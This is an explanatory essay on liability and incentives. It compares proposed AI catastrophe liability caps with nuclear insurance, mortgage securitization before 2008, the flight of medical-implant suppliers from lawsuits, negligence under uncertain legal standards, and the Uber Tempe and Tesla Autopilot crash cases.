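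Trout defends the ceiling by arguing that liability much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But society is sometimes better off when they do less. Suppose the invented firm that gains $2 billion from deploying a system has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. With a $200 billion ceiling, fair insurance would cost $1 billion, so the firm would expect to gain $1 billion and would deploy. The expected damage would be $5 billion, so society would expect a net loss of $3 billion. Trout also argues that AI benefits people who do not pay for it. In this example, those benefits would have to exceed $3 billion to justify deployment.

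*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The Price-Anderson Act channels liability to the company that runs the reactor and protects the reactor's manufacturer, the closest nuclear equivalent of an AI developer. Trout would instead channel liability to the AI developer, reasoning that the more autonomous a system is, the less its user can do to prevent harm. Where users can still prevent much of the harm, exclusive developer liability would remove their reason to check the system's work, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

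AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers split a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, about 240 times a reactor owner's maximum share per reactor. After almost 70 years of experience, private insurers offer $500 million in coverage per nuclear plant, 1/400 of Trout's $200 billion figure. Trout would use government reinsurance or guarantees for risks too large for private insurers. In a later article, Trout concludes that suitable insurance is unlikely to develop without government intervention. There, Trout favors a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through insurers they own.

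Courts and insurers would also need to agree on what counts as an AI accident. A nuclear accident releases measurable radiation from a known site, while several companies may have modified or combined the AI systems involved in a loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over which events the insurance would cover and how much coverage each event should have.

Reactor owners also need a license from a regulator that has studied how their plants can fail. Trout says insurance could not fully replace regulation of AI, but expects insurers' research to make regulation easier. Yet after decades of such research on reactors, estimates of the uninsured risk still ranged from thousands of dollars a year to millions. *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear than those of nuclear accidents. Until insurers can tell which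 precautions reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, they cannot offer a developer a reliable discount for taking them.

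## Mortgage lending before 2008: risk passed along a chain

Before 2008, an American mortgage lender could sell a risky loan and pass most of the loss to the buyer if the borrower stopped paying, whereas a reactor's owner at least stands to lose its own plant in an accident. In the private market, the average loan became part of a security about 14 weeks after the lender made it (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2025, *Screen More, Sell Later*).

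The risk here is credit risk, the chance that a borrower will not repay, rather than liability for injury, so investors could lose money without a court finding anyone at fault. The incentive is comparable because the lender pays to check a borrower, but avoiding a bad loan saves money for whoever would have owned it when the borrower defaulted. A lender that expects to bear a tenth of the loss has as little reason to check borrowers as a firm has to check its AI agents when it pays for a tenth of the harm they do.

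The problem should be milder for mortgages because investors chose to buy these loans. Like the diners in Shavell's restaurant example, they could pay less for a product they distrusted, provided they could tell which lenders were careless.

### From broker to investor

A bank that kept its mortgages found the borrowers, lent the money, collected the payments and took the losses. Securitization divided these jobs among separate firms. A packager, often an investment bank, bought loans from lenders and pooled them in a separate legal entity, which sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) describes the conflicts of interest along this chain.

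| Party | Income | Loss if the borrower defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | A fee from the borrower, often with a further payment from the lender | Usually none |
| Lender | Fees and the sale price of the loan | Losses on loans it kept or had to buy back |
| Packager | The margin between the cost of the loans and the price of the securities | Losses on loans it had not yet sold and securities it kept |
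| Rating agency | A fee from the packager | None directly, though bad ratings could damage its reputation |
| Servicer, which collected the payments | Fees for as long as it handled the loan | Future fees, though investors reimbursed its expenses |
| Investor | Interest | Most of the rest |

Investors in the lowest-ranking securities took the first losses, and those in the highest-ranking lost nothing until the lower ones were worthless. Packagers also pooled low-rated securities to make new ones. The argument for doing so was that if one security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time, and rating agencies accepted it, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation.

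Buyers knew that lenders might pass on bad loans, so they made lenders promise to buy back any that defaulted within the first few months or broke the agreed standards. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (Frame, 2017) points out that such promises work only if the lender stays in business. National Mortgage News reports that New Century, the second-largest subprime lender (one that lent to people with poor credit), reduced its reserve for repurchase claims in 2006 while investors were filing large numbers of them. The company reported a profit for the third quarter of that year and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Like Shavell's judgment-proof injurer, it was liable for more than it could pay.

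Subprime lending grew from $190 billion in 2001 to $600 billion in 2006, and the share that lenders sold as securities rose from 46% to 75%. Defaults then rose sharply, but this does not prove that selling loans made lenders careless, because house prices stopped rising in the same period and lenders may have sold different kinds of loans from those they kept.

### Borrowers on either side of 620

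*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) tries to separate these explanations by comparing nearly identical borrowers whose loans differed in how easily a lender could sell them. The comparison uses the FICO score, which summarizes a person's credit history but leaves out income and assets. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy and guarantee mortgages, warned lenders to be cautious about scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same number as a rule of thumb, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather than 619.

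A two-point difference in credit score barely helps predict whether someone will repay. But a lender can also learn things that never reach the investor, such as how secure the borrower's job seems. Gathering this "soft" information takes effort, and a lender that expects to sell the loan has less reason to gather it.

The data covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. The main results concern low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. About twice as many of these loans went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. Interest rates and down payments were similar on both sides, yet borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted 10% to 25% more often, although their slightly higher scores should have made them safer. Since about 5% of loans defaulted within two years,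 the gap was 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

Keys and colleagues tested whether the gap in defaults arose because lenders kept their best loans above the cutoff and sold the rest. They looked separately at independent lenders, which had no deposits to fund loans and sold nearly everything they made, and found a gap about as large. For fully documented loans, the number of sales doubled at a different score, 600, but defaults did not rise there. That fits the theory, because a lender with proof of income has less to learn from soft information.

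Keys and colleagues also studied the effect of a change in liability. A Georgia law on abusive lending, which took effect in October 2002, let borrowers sue the buyers of some mortgages as well as the original lenders, with no limit on punitive damages. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools containing Georgia loans, and the legislature weakened the law within months. New Jersey passed and then relaxed a similar law. While the original laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95%, and borrowers above the cutoff defaulted less often than those below it. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had been checking borrowers below 620 more carefully because their loans were harder to sell.

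### A cutoff that lenders may have chosen anyway

In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute this explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac addressed their guidelines to lenders, not to investors. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Loans below 620 remained eligible for sale. The two companies also built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used, even for loans they meant to keep.

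A lender that bears every loss can still have good reason to use a cutoff, because a detailed review has a fixed cost. In a simplified version of Bubb and Kaufman's model, let p be the chance of default, d the chance that a review catches a borrower who would default, L the loss from a default and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c.

Suppose a review costs $1,000 and catches a quarter of future defaulters, each of whom would cost the lender $50,000. The review pays for itself only if the borrower's chance of default is above 8%. The lender therefore reviews borrowers with an 8.1% chance and rejects the defaulters it catches, so 6.2% of the loans it makes to this group go bad. It doesn't review borrowers with a 7.9% chance, and 7.9% of their loans go bad. The default rate jumps at the cutoff even though the lender keeps every loan.

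If the theory of Keys and colleagues were right, lenders should have sold a larger share of their loans above 620. A count of sold loans cannot show this, since the number that lenders kept might have doubled too. Bubb and Kaufman used data on both kinds for 2003 to 2007:

| Loans | Cutoff | Change in default rate (percentage points) | Change in share sold (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
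| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Too large for them | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Too large for them | 660 | +3.2 | No significant change |

Defaults jumped in every case, but the share of loans sold hardly changed. The cutoffs also remained in place in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had closed.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* with their own data on loans that lenders kept. They argued that the private market had to be studied separately from the one that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dominated. For low-documentation loans in the private market, they found that lenders did sell a larger share of those with credit scores above 620 and sold them faster.

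Bubb and Kaufman doubt that the markets were separate, because 18% of the smaller loans belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to a private packager at another. They also object to singling out low-documentation loans. Deciding whether to ask for proof of income is part of checking a borrower, and lenders asked for it less often when credit scores were above 620, so looking only at low-documentation loans could itself create a difference in defaults. The Georgia and New Jersey laws banned some risky lending practices outright, so they could have changed defaults without affecting sales. Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws did not change the share of loans sold.

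Both sides expect lenders to have checked borrowers more carefully below a credit score of 620, and newer evidence confirms that they did. Adelino and colleagues measured the days between application and closing for low-documentation loans. Loans just below the cutoff took longer than those just above it, by up to 2.4 days for Alt-A loans, which went to borrowers with better credit, and by about half a day for subprime loans. But the extra time doesn't show whether lenders were responding to how easily they could sell the loans or to instructions from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

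The default gap at 620 is therefore weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, but selling them may still have done harm. If the lender in the example expected to bear only half of each loss, a review would not be worth its cost until the chance of default reached 16%, so the lender would stop reviewing borrowers whose chance of default was between 8% and 16%. Comparing borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 would miss most of that change.

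Frame reviews studies that compare loans lenders sold with loans they kept, and the results are mixed. In one study, privately securitized prime loans did worse than similar loans that lenders kept, but subprime ones did better. The subprime advantage came entirely from loans that defaulted in the first six months and so stayed with the lender, which suggests that the buyers' early-default rules had some effect. The clearest problems were in low-documentation loans. At New Century, these loans performed especially badly when the borrower was an employee who could easily have proved their income. The lender could identify these borrowers, but investors could not. Frame concludes that selling loans probably did not weaken lenders' checks on borrowers beyond what low-documentation lending already implied.

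### Losses that reached taxpayers

House prices peaked in July 2006 and fell by more than 27% over the next five and a half years, wiping out the owner's equity on nearly a quarter of mortgaged homes. Securities that were expected to default independently lost value together. Analysts at large investment banks had understood that falling prices would cause many subprime defaults, but they thought a large national fall was very unlikely. Frame also cites evidence that the biggest financial firms had kept too much mortgage risk. Those firms misjudged a danger to themselves, so passing risk to others cannot fully explain the crisis.

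The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the result the greatest financial crisis since the Great Depression. Many people who lost jobs or savings had never bought or sold a mortgage security. Taxpayers were exposed through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose debts investors had long expected the government to cover, although it had not explicitly promised to. The government took control of both companies in 2008, and the Treasury eventually provided them with almost $188 billion. That figure does not subtract the dividends paid on the shares the Treasury received.

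Expecting a rescue affects incentives differently from splitting a loss among private parties. Each party in a private chain has reason to charge for its share of the loss, however it is divided. An investor who lends $100 with a 5% chance of losing all of it needs interest of about 5.3% to break even. If the investor thinks the government would cover the loss in four cases out of five, about 1% is enough. The borrowing firm pays much less for taking the same risk, and the taxpayers who bear most of that risk cannot charge for it or refuse it. The terms of a private split are also known in advance, while a rescue depends on how much damage a failure would do to everyone else. New Century went bankrupt, but the government supported the two companies at the center of the mortgage market.

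Lenders generally sold Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac safer mortgages than the ones they kept, though this had begun to change by 2007, and most subprime loans went into private securities that carried no government guarantee. So the expectation of a rescue did not simply lead the two companies to guarantee the worst loans. But they did invest in the private securities, financing about 30% of all securitized subprime debt.

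### Making sellers keep 5% of the risk

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires firms that turn loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The law exempts "qualified residential mortgages", which regulators defined in 2014 as loans that meet federal standards for a borrower's ability to repay. Lenders must verify the borrower's income, and interest-only loans do not qualify, but there is no minimum down payment. Guarantees from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also satisfy the rule while the government controls and financially supports the two companies. Exempting loans with verified income fits the finding that problems were concentrated in low-documentation lending.

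The effect of a 5% stake depends on its form, which regulators let sellers choose. Suppose a pool of $100 million in mortgages loses $3 million. A seller that kept 5% of every security loses $150,000. One that kept only the lowest-ranking securities, with a face value of $5 million, loses the whole $3 million. The second seller therefore has a much stronger reason to avoid bad loans, until losses pass $5 million and others bear any further losses.

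With an even 5% share, the lender in the earlier example would save at most $625 by reviewing a borrower who was certain to default, so it would never pay $1,000 for the review. The duty to keep the stake also falls on the packager. Unless the packager arranges for the lender to take some of that stake, the rule may affect a careless lender only through the price or terms the packager offers.

Evidence from before the rule suggests that loans are better when sellers keep larger stakes. Adelino and colleagues cite a study in which mortgage pools had fewer delinquencies when sellers kept more of the riskiest securities. Low-documentation pools also lost less when the lender and the packager belonged to the same company. But sellers chose these arrangements, and those with good loans may have kept more to reassure buyers. A stake that the law requires of every seller cannot reassure buyers in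 that way, though it could still make sellers more careful.

The rule's effect on home lending is hard to measure because the risky lending it was meant to restrain had mostly stopped by the time the rule took effect for mortgages in December 2015. Frame found virtually no new private mortgage securities between the crash and 2015.

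## Medical implants: suppliers who left for fear of lawsuits

The lenders and drillers in the earlier cases took risks partly because other people would bear the losses. Unclear liability can also have the opposite effect and drive firms out of useful work. In the early 1990s, patients sued companies that had supplied plastics and silicone for medical implants but had not designed the implants. Courts almost never held the suppliers liable, but many suppliers still stopped selling to implant makers.

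### Five cents of Teflon

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and the device became popular with oral surgeons, who noticed only years later that it could break apart and damage bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, patients instead sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon used in the implant.

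In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, a study of how liability risk affected the implant industry, Galasso and Luo (2022) report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. Each implant contained five cents' worth of its material. The House Judiciary Committee's (1998) report on the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* put the cost of the defense at only "several million dollars", which is still far more than DuPont earned from the material.

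The law favored DuPont. Courts generally hold that the supplier of a general-purpose material is not responsible for the safety of a product that another company designs, because the supplier would otherwise need an expert in every customer's business. The committee found no final judgment against a supplier of implant materials. In the basic model, the chance of being held liable, q, was therefore close to zero, and so was expected liability. But the model leaves out the cost of defending a case that the firm wins. Suppose a supplier earns $1,000 a year from implant makers and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of facing litigation like DuPont's. Its expected legal costs are $40,000 a year, so it does better to leave the market even if it is certain to win.

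Many suppliers left the implant market. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont told customers that it would do the same within about a year, citing "unpredictable and excessive costs". In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers lost little revenue by leaving, since revenue from selling these materials for implants was only 0.005% of the revenue from other uses.

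Instead of leaving, a supplier could have raised its price to cover the risk. In Galasso and Luo's model, the amounts that implant makers would pay for a unit of material are spread evenly between zero and $1, and the material costs nothing to produce. Without liability, the supplier charges 50 cents. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and sells 40% less. Once the legal cost passes $1, no customer would pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves. In practice, suppliers also struggled to charge riskier customers more, because they did not know which implants were safe and customers could resell the material. Many suppliers that stayed made customers promise to cover any legal costs and prove that they had the insurance or assets to do so.

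### The effect on new implants

Members of the House committee who opposed changing the law saw no evidence of a shortage. They pointed out that a 1997 register of medical devices still listed several makers of almost every implant said to be at risk. But existing implants could remain on sale while companies stopped developing new ones.

Galasso and Luo looked for this effect in US patent applications from 1985 to 1995. They compared technologies in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants with other medical device technologies. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the product failures themselves might have discouraged research. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterward, each implant technology averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the comparison group, a 36% drop.

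That percentage assumes that implant patents would otherwise have grown by the same number as other patents. Two alternative models in the online appendix to the Galasso and Luo article compare percentage growth instead, and they imply smaller falls:

| Measure of innovation | Change relative to other devices |
|---|---|
| Patents, assuming equal growth in numbers | −36% |
| Patents, percentage growth, adjusted for earlier patenting | −27% |
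| Patents, percentage growth within each type of technology | −14% |
| FDA applications for the highest-risk devices | −50% |

The margin of error for the 14% fall just includes zero. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

Several findings suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause of the decline in patenting. Foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, reduced their patenting less than American ones. Implant procedures did not decline relative to other hospital procedures, so weaker demand is an unlikely explanation. The timing fits less well, because patenting began to fall in 1990, two years before Dow left and three before DuPont announced its withdrawal. Implant makers may have seen the shortage coming, or they may have feared lawsuits against themselves. The gap grew to about four times its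 1990 size by 1995, as more suppliers left.

Patenting fell among implant makers of every size and for both important and minor inventions, with importance measured by how often later patents cited them. It fell less at the six largest firms, which could afford to protect suppliers from legal costs. Research on the materials did not decline, even at DuPont. The suppliers therefore avoided the lawsuits with almost no harm to their own business, while implant makers and patients lost new products.

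### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the Act, a supplier is liable for an implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet agreed specifications. A court can dismiss other claims early, usually before the patient's lawyers can demand the supplier's internal documents. If the lawsuit against the manufacturer later shows that the supplier's negligence caused the injury, the court can bring the supplier back into the case. The Act does not cover claims over silicone breast implants.

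The Act mostly restated protections that courts already gave suppliers, but it made them cheaper to use. In its first 18 years, suppliers invoked it five times and won each time. Four or five years after it passed, American implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices but had not risen above it, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as suggestive evidence that the Act worked, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better contracts.

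This protection weakened patients' rights. If an implant maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, patients can collect from the supplier only under one of the Act's exceptions. The dissenting committee members warned that dismissing suppliers early could keep patients from finding the evidence of negligence they would need to bring a supplier back into the case.

Lawsuits against implant makers themselves have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending major lawsuits over one category of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in that category. Its other categories were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer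 than earlier ones. A manufacturer can respond to liability by improving its design, but DuPont had no control over Vitek's design and could protect itself only by refusing to sell.

### When the required level of care is unclear

DuPont's legal duties were fairly clear, but many firms do not know how much care a court will later call reasonable. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the standard analysis of this uncertainty. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), gives the mathematics.

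Let q(x) be the chance that a court finds a firm negligent when it spends x on care. A firm that can pay for any harm it does then minimizes

x + q(x) · p(x) · h.

At the socially best level, x\*, one more dollar of care saves society exactly one dollar in expected harm. The firm gains from that dollar in two ways. It saves q(x\*) dollars, since it pays for the harm only if the court finds it negligent. It also becomes less likely to be found negligent. If the extra dollar lowers that chance by k, the reduction is worth k · p(x\*)h to the firm. The firm therefore has reason to spend more than x\* if

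k · p(x\*)h > 1 − q(x\*)

and less than x\* if the left side is smaller. The right side is the firm's chance of escaping liability at x\*.

An invented example shows both outcomes, with amounts in millions of dollars. In the first case, the court looks closely at how careful the firm was. In the second, victims often cannot prove fault, whatever the firm did.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Cost to society | Chance of liability, close scrutiny | Firm's cost | Chance of liability, weak proof | Firm's cost |
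|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 90% | 11 | 35% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | **10** | 50% | 7 | 30% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 10% | **6.5** | 25% | 7.25 |

Society does best when the firm spends 4. Under close scrutiny, the firm spends 6. The last 2 it spends prevents only 1 of expected harm but cuts its expected liability from 3 to 0.5. Where proof is weak, the firm's cheapest choice is to spend 2. Spending another 2 would prevent 4 of expected harm but reduce its expected liability by only 1.7.

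The two errors need opposite remedies. Doubling damages would make the firm facing weak proof spend 4, and cutting them by a quarter would make the firm under close scrutiny spend the same. The usual advice to multiply damages by 1/q can therefore make an overcautious firm even more cautious.

Overspending also depends on how courts calculate damages. In the example, a firm that just misses the standard pays for the whole accident, so taking a little more care can save it a great deal. If the court charged only for the extra harm caused by falling short, a firm that just missed the standard would pay almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that firms would then never overspend, and would underspend whenever they had some chance of escaping liability. They also find that risk-averse firms take more care, and that overspending is more likely when much expected harm remains despite proper care.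 A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues that clearer law tends to increase compliance, which suggests that underspending may be the more common error.

A vague legal standard can affect whether a firm sells a product at all more than it affects how much care the firm takes. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that when regulators or victims are more likely to pursue worse violations, a firm may adjust its care only slightly as the law becomes less certain, yet still suffer a substantial loss. In the example, a firm facing a clear standard of 4 would spend 4 and owe nothing, but close scrutiny under a vague standard costs it 6.5. If the product earns 5, the firm sells it only under the clear standard.

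Dropping the product is good for society if only the seller benefits from it, because it would cost 10 and produce a gain of 5. But if customers would also gain 10 beyond the price they pay, the total benefit is 15, and society is worse off without the product.

### Benefits that the innovator does not capture

This last case underlies a common argument for limiting liability. Under strict liability, the firm would pay 4 for care and 6 in expected damages, a total of 10. It earns only 5, so it would abandon a product worth 15. A firm that pays for all the harm it does but receives only part of the benefit will do too little. Business groups in Europe have raised a similar concern about applying stricter product liability to AI.

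Manufacturers can capture only a small share of a new implant's value. For four common types, including pacemakers and artificial hips, Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost $11.9 billion a year. Manufacturers lost only $1.2 billion of this in profit, while patients, doctors and hospitals lost $10.6 billion. With more cautious assumptions about how many hospitals would have used the new devices, the total falls to $4.1 billion. Neither total fully counts the injuries the devices might have caused.

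One reply is that the firm could raise its price to cover its liability, since customers who gain 10 from the product would rather pay 5 more than lose it. If the injured people are customers, they also get the increase back on average as compensation. The argument for limiting liability is stronger when the firm cannot raise its price, or when the benefits go to people who never pay the firm, such as rivals that copy an invention. It is also stronger when the money goes to lawyers, as most or all of DuPont's $40 million did, because that spending neither compensates victims nor makes products safer.

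Another reply is that a liability limit favors more dangerous products. Suppose two products bring the public equal benefits, but one has an expected harm of 6 and the other 1. Complete protection from liability is worth 6 to the first maker and 1 to the second. A research grant or tax credit could reward both equally and leave each with a reason to reduce harm. But a government would have to pay for the grant and judge which products deserve it.

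Whether to limit liability depends on who receives the benefits that the producer does not capture, whether prices can rise, and how much care a limit would discourage. Protecting material suppliers probably did little to reduce safety, because they did not design implants. The same protection would be harder to justify for implant makers, whose devices became safer after lawsuits.

### When uncertainty deters and when it encourages

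The same unclear law can drive one firm out of a market and leave another with too little reason to be careful. The main differences are these:

| Condition | Uncertainty deters | Uncertainty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's assets | Large enough to attract lawsuits | Too small to pay for the harm |
| Lawsuits | Likely, and expensive even if the firm wins | Rare, because victims cannot trace or prove the cause |
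| Effect of more care on the chance of liability | Large | Small |
| Damages for narrowly missing the standard | The whole loss | Only the extra harm |
| Importance of the product to the firm | A tiny part of its sales | Most of its business |

Even a wealthy firm may take too little care if victims cannot trace harm to it, while a small firm may leave a market if it cannot afford to defend even one lawsuit.

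Galasso and Luo expect AI and robotics to be vulnerable to the problem implant makers faced, because start-ups in these fields often depend on large suppliers of general-purpose components. A small company that builds a medical tool on a large developer's AI model is in a position like Vitek's, and the developer might refuse to serve it for the same reasons DuPont did. But unlike DuPont, the developer can often make its product safer for that use, so the threat of liability could also lead it to improve the model.

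## Driverless cars: who pays when no one is driving

Many self-driving cars have a person behind the wheel to watch the system, so that person, as well as the developer, can prevent a crash. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of accidents of any AI systems, and the blame has fallen sometimes on the person and sometimes on the company.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

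The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation. Uber relied on Vasquez to step in, but she was looking down toward her phone, and her account was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

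Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. But Uber made Volvo's braking available after the crash, so the conflict could be solved. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation probably overstates how well its braking would have worked.

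Supervision was also weak. Uber had replaced two-person crews with a single operator, even though people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention (automation complacency). Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance a few months earlier.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (*U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, Insurance Journal, 2019).

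The driver, Vasquez, was criminally charged, but Uber was not. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor did not explain the decision on Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

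The most likely explanation is that Vasquez's failure was easier to prove. Video showed her looking away from the road seconds before the fatal crash. Uber was easy to identify as a company, but responsibility for its failures was spread across the many people who had made design, staffing and training decisions over months. Perhaps none of them had done enough alone to commit a crime.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program, as Fortune (2019) reported. Because an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, Uber could not have avoided paying damages by blaming Vasquez. If the family had gone to court, it would still have had to build its own case, because federal law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

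### Blame and the nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that cases like this one follow a pattern in which a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology and the people who designed and manage it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main examples is the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for them. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank and got it wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that repeatedly clogged.

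Vasquez fits this description less well. She had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Elish's defenders can reply that inattention is a predictable result of the job Uber designed, and both points can be true. But if operators were always excused, they would have less reason to watch the road, just as deployers in De Chiara and colleagues' model stop checking when the developer alone is liable.

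Elish chose her cases as cautionary tales, so they cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. In two of them, expert investigators looked beyond the operators. The laboratory finding that observers hold people more responsible when their teammate is an AI gives her argument some independent support. But the company may still pay the damages even when the public blames the operator. The financial incentive weakens more when the person at the wheel is a customer, because a manufacturer is not vicariously liable for its customers.

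### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls a car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention at all times. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

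Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes two alleged design defects: Autopilot could operate on roads Tesla had not designed it for, and it did too little to keep drivers attentive. A driver who ignored its warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the victims testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called that testimony speculative.

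In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the main amounts:

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Victims' total loss, as the jury valued it | about $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | about $243 million |

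McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Without punitive damages, Tesla would have paid only a third of the loss in a case that it lost. With them, it owes about 1.9 times the loss. If Tesla lost 53% of all such cases, awards of this size would make its expected payment equal to the harm. (Jurors do not calculate punitive damages this way. They award them to punish.)

Tesla has probably lost far fewer than that. Autopilot had already contributed to more than a dozen US deaths without a significant finding of liability. The victim in most fatal Autopilot crashes was the driver, and a driver who is 67% at fault recovers nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's expected liability therefore depends heavily on whether its car hits a bystander. It also depends on evidence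 that Tesla holds. The trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The verdict seems to have raised what Tesla expected to pay in other cases, though the terms of those settlements might show otherwise.

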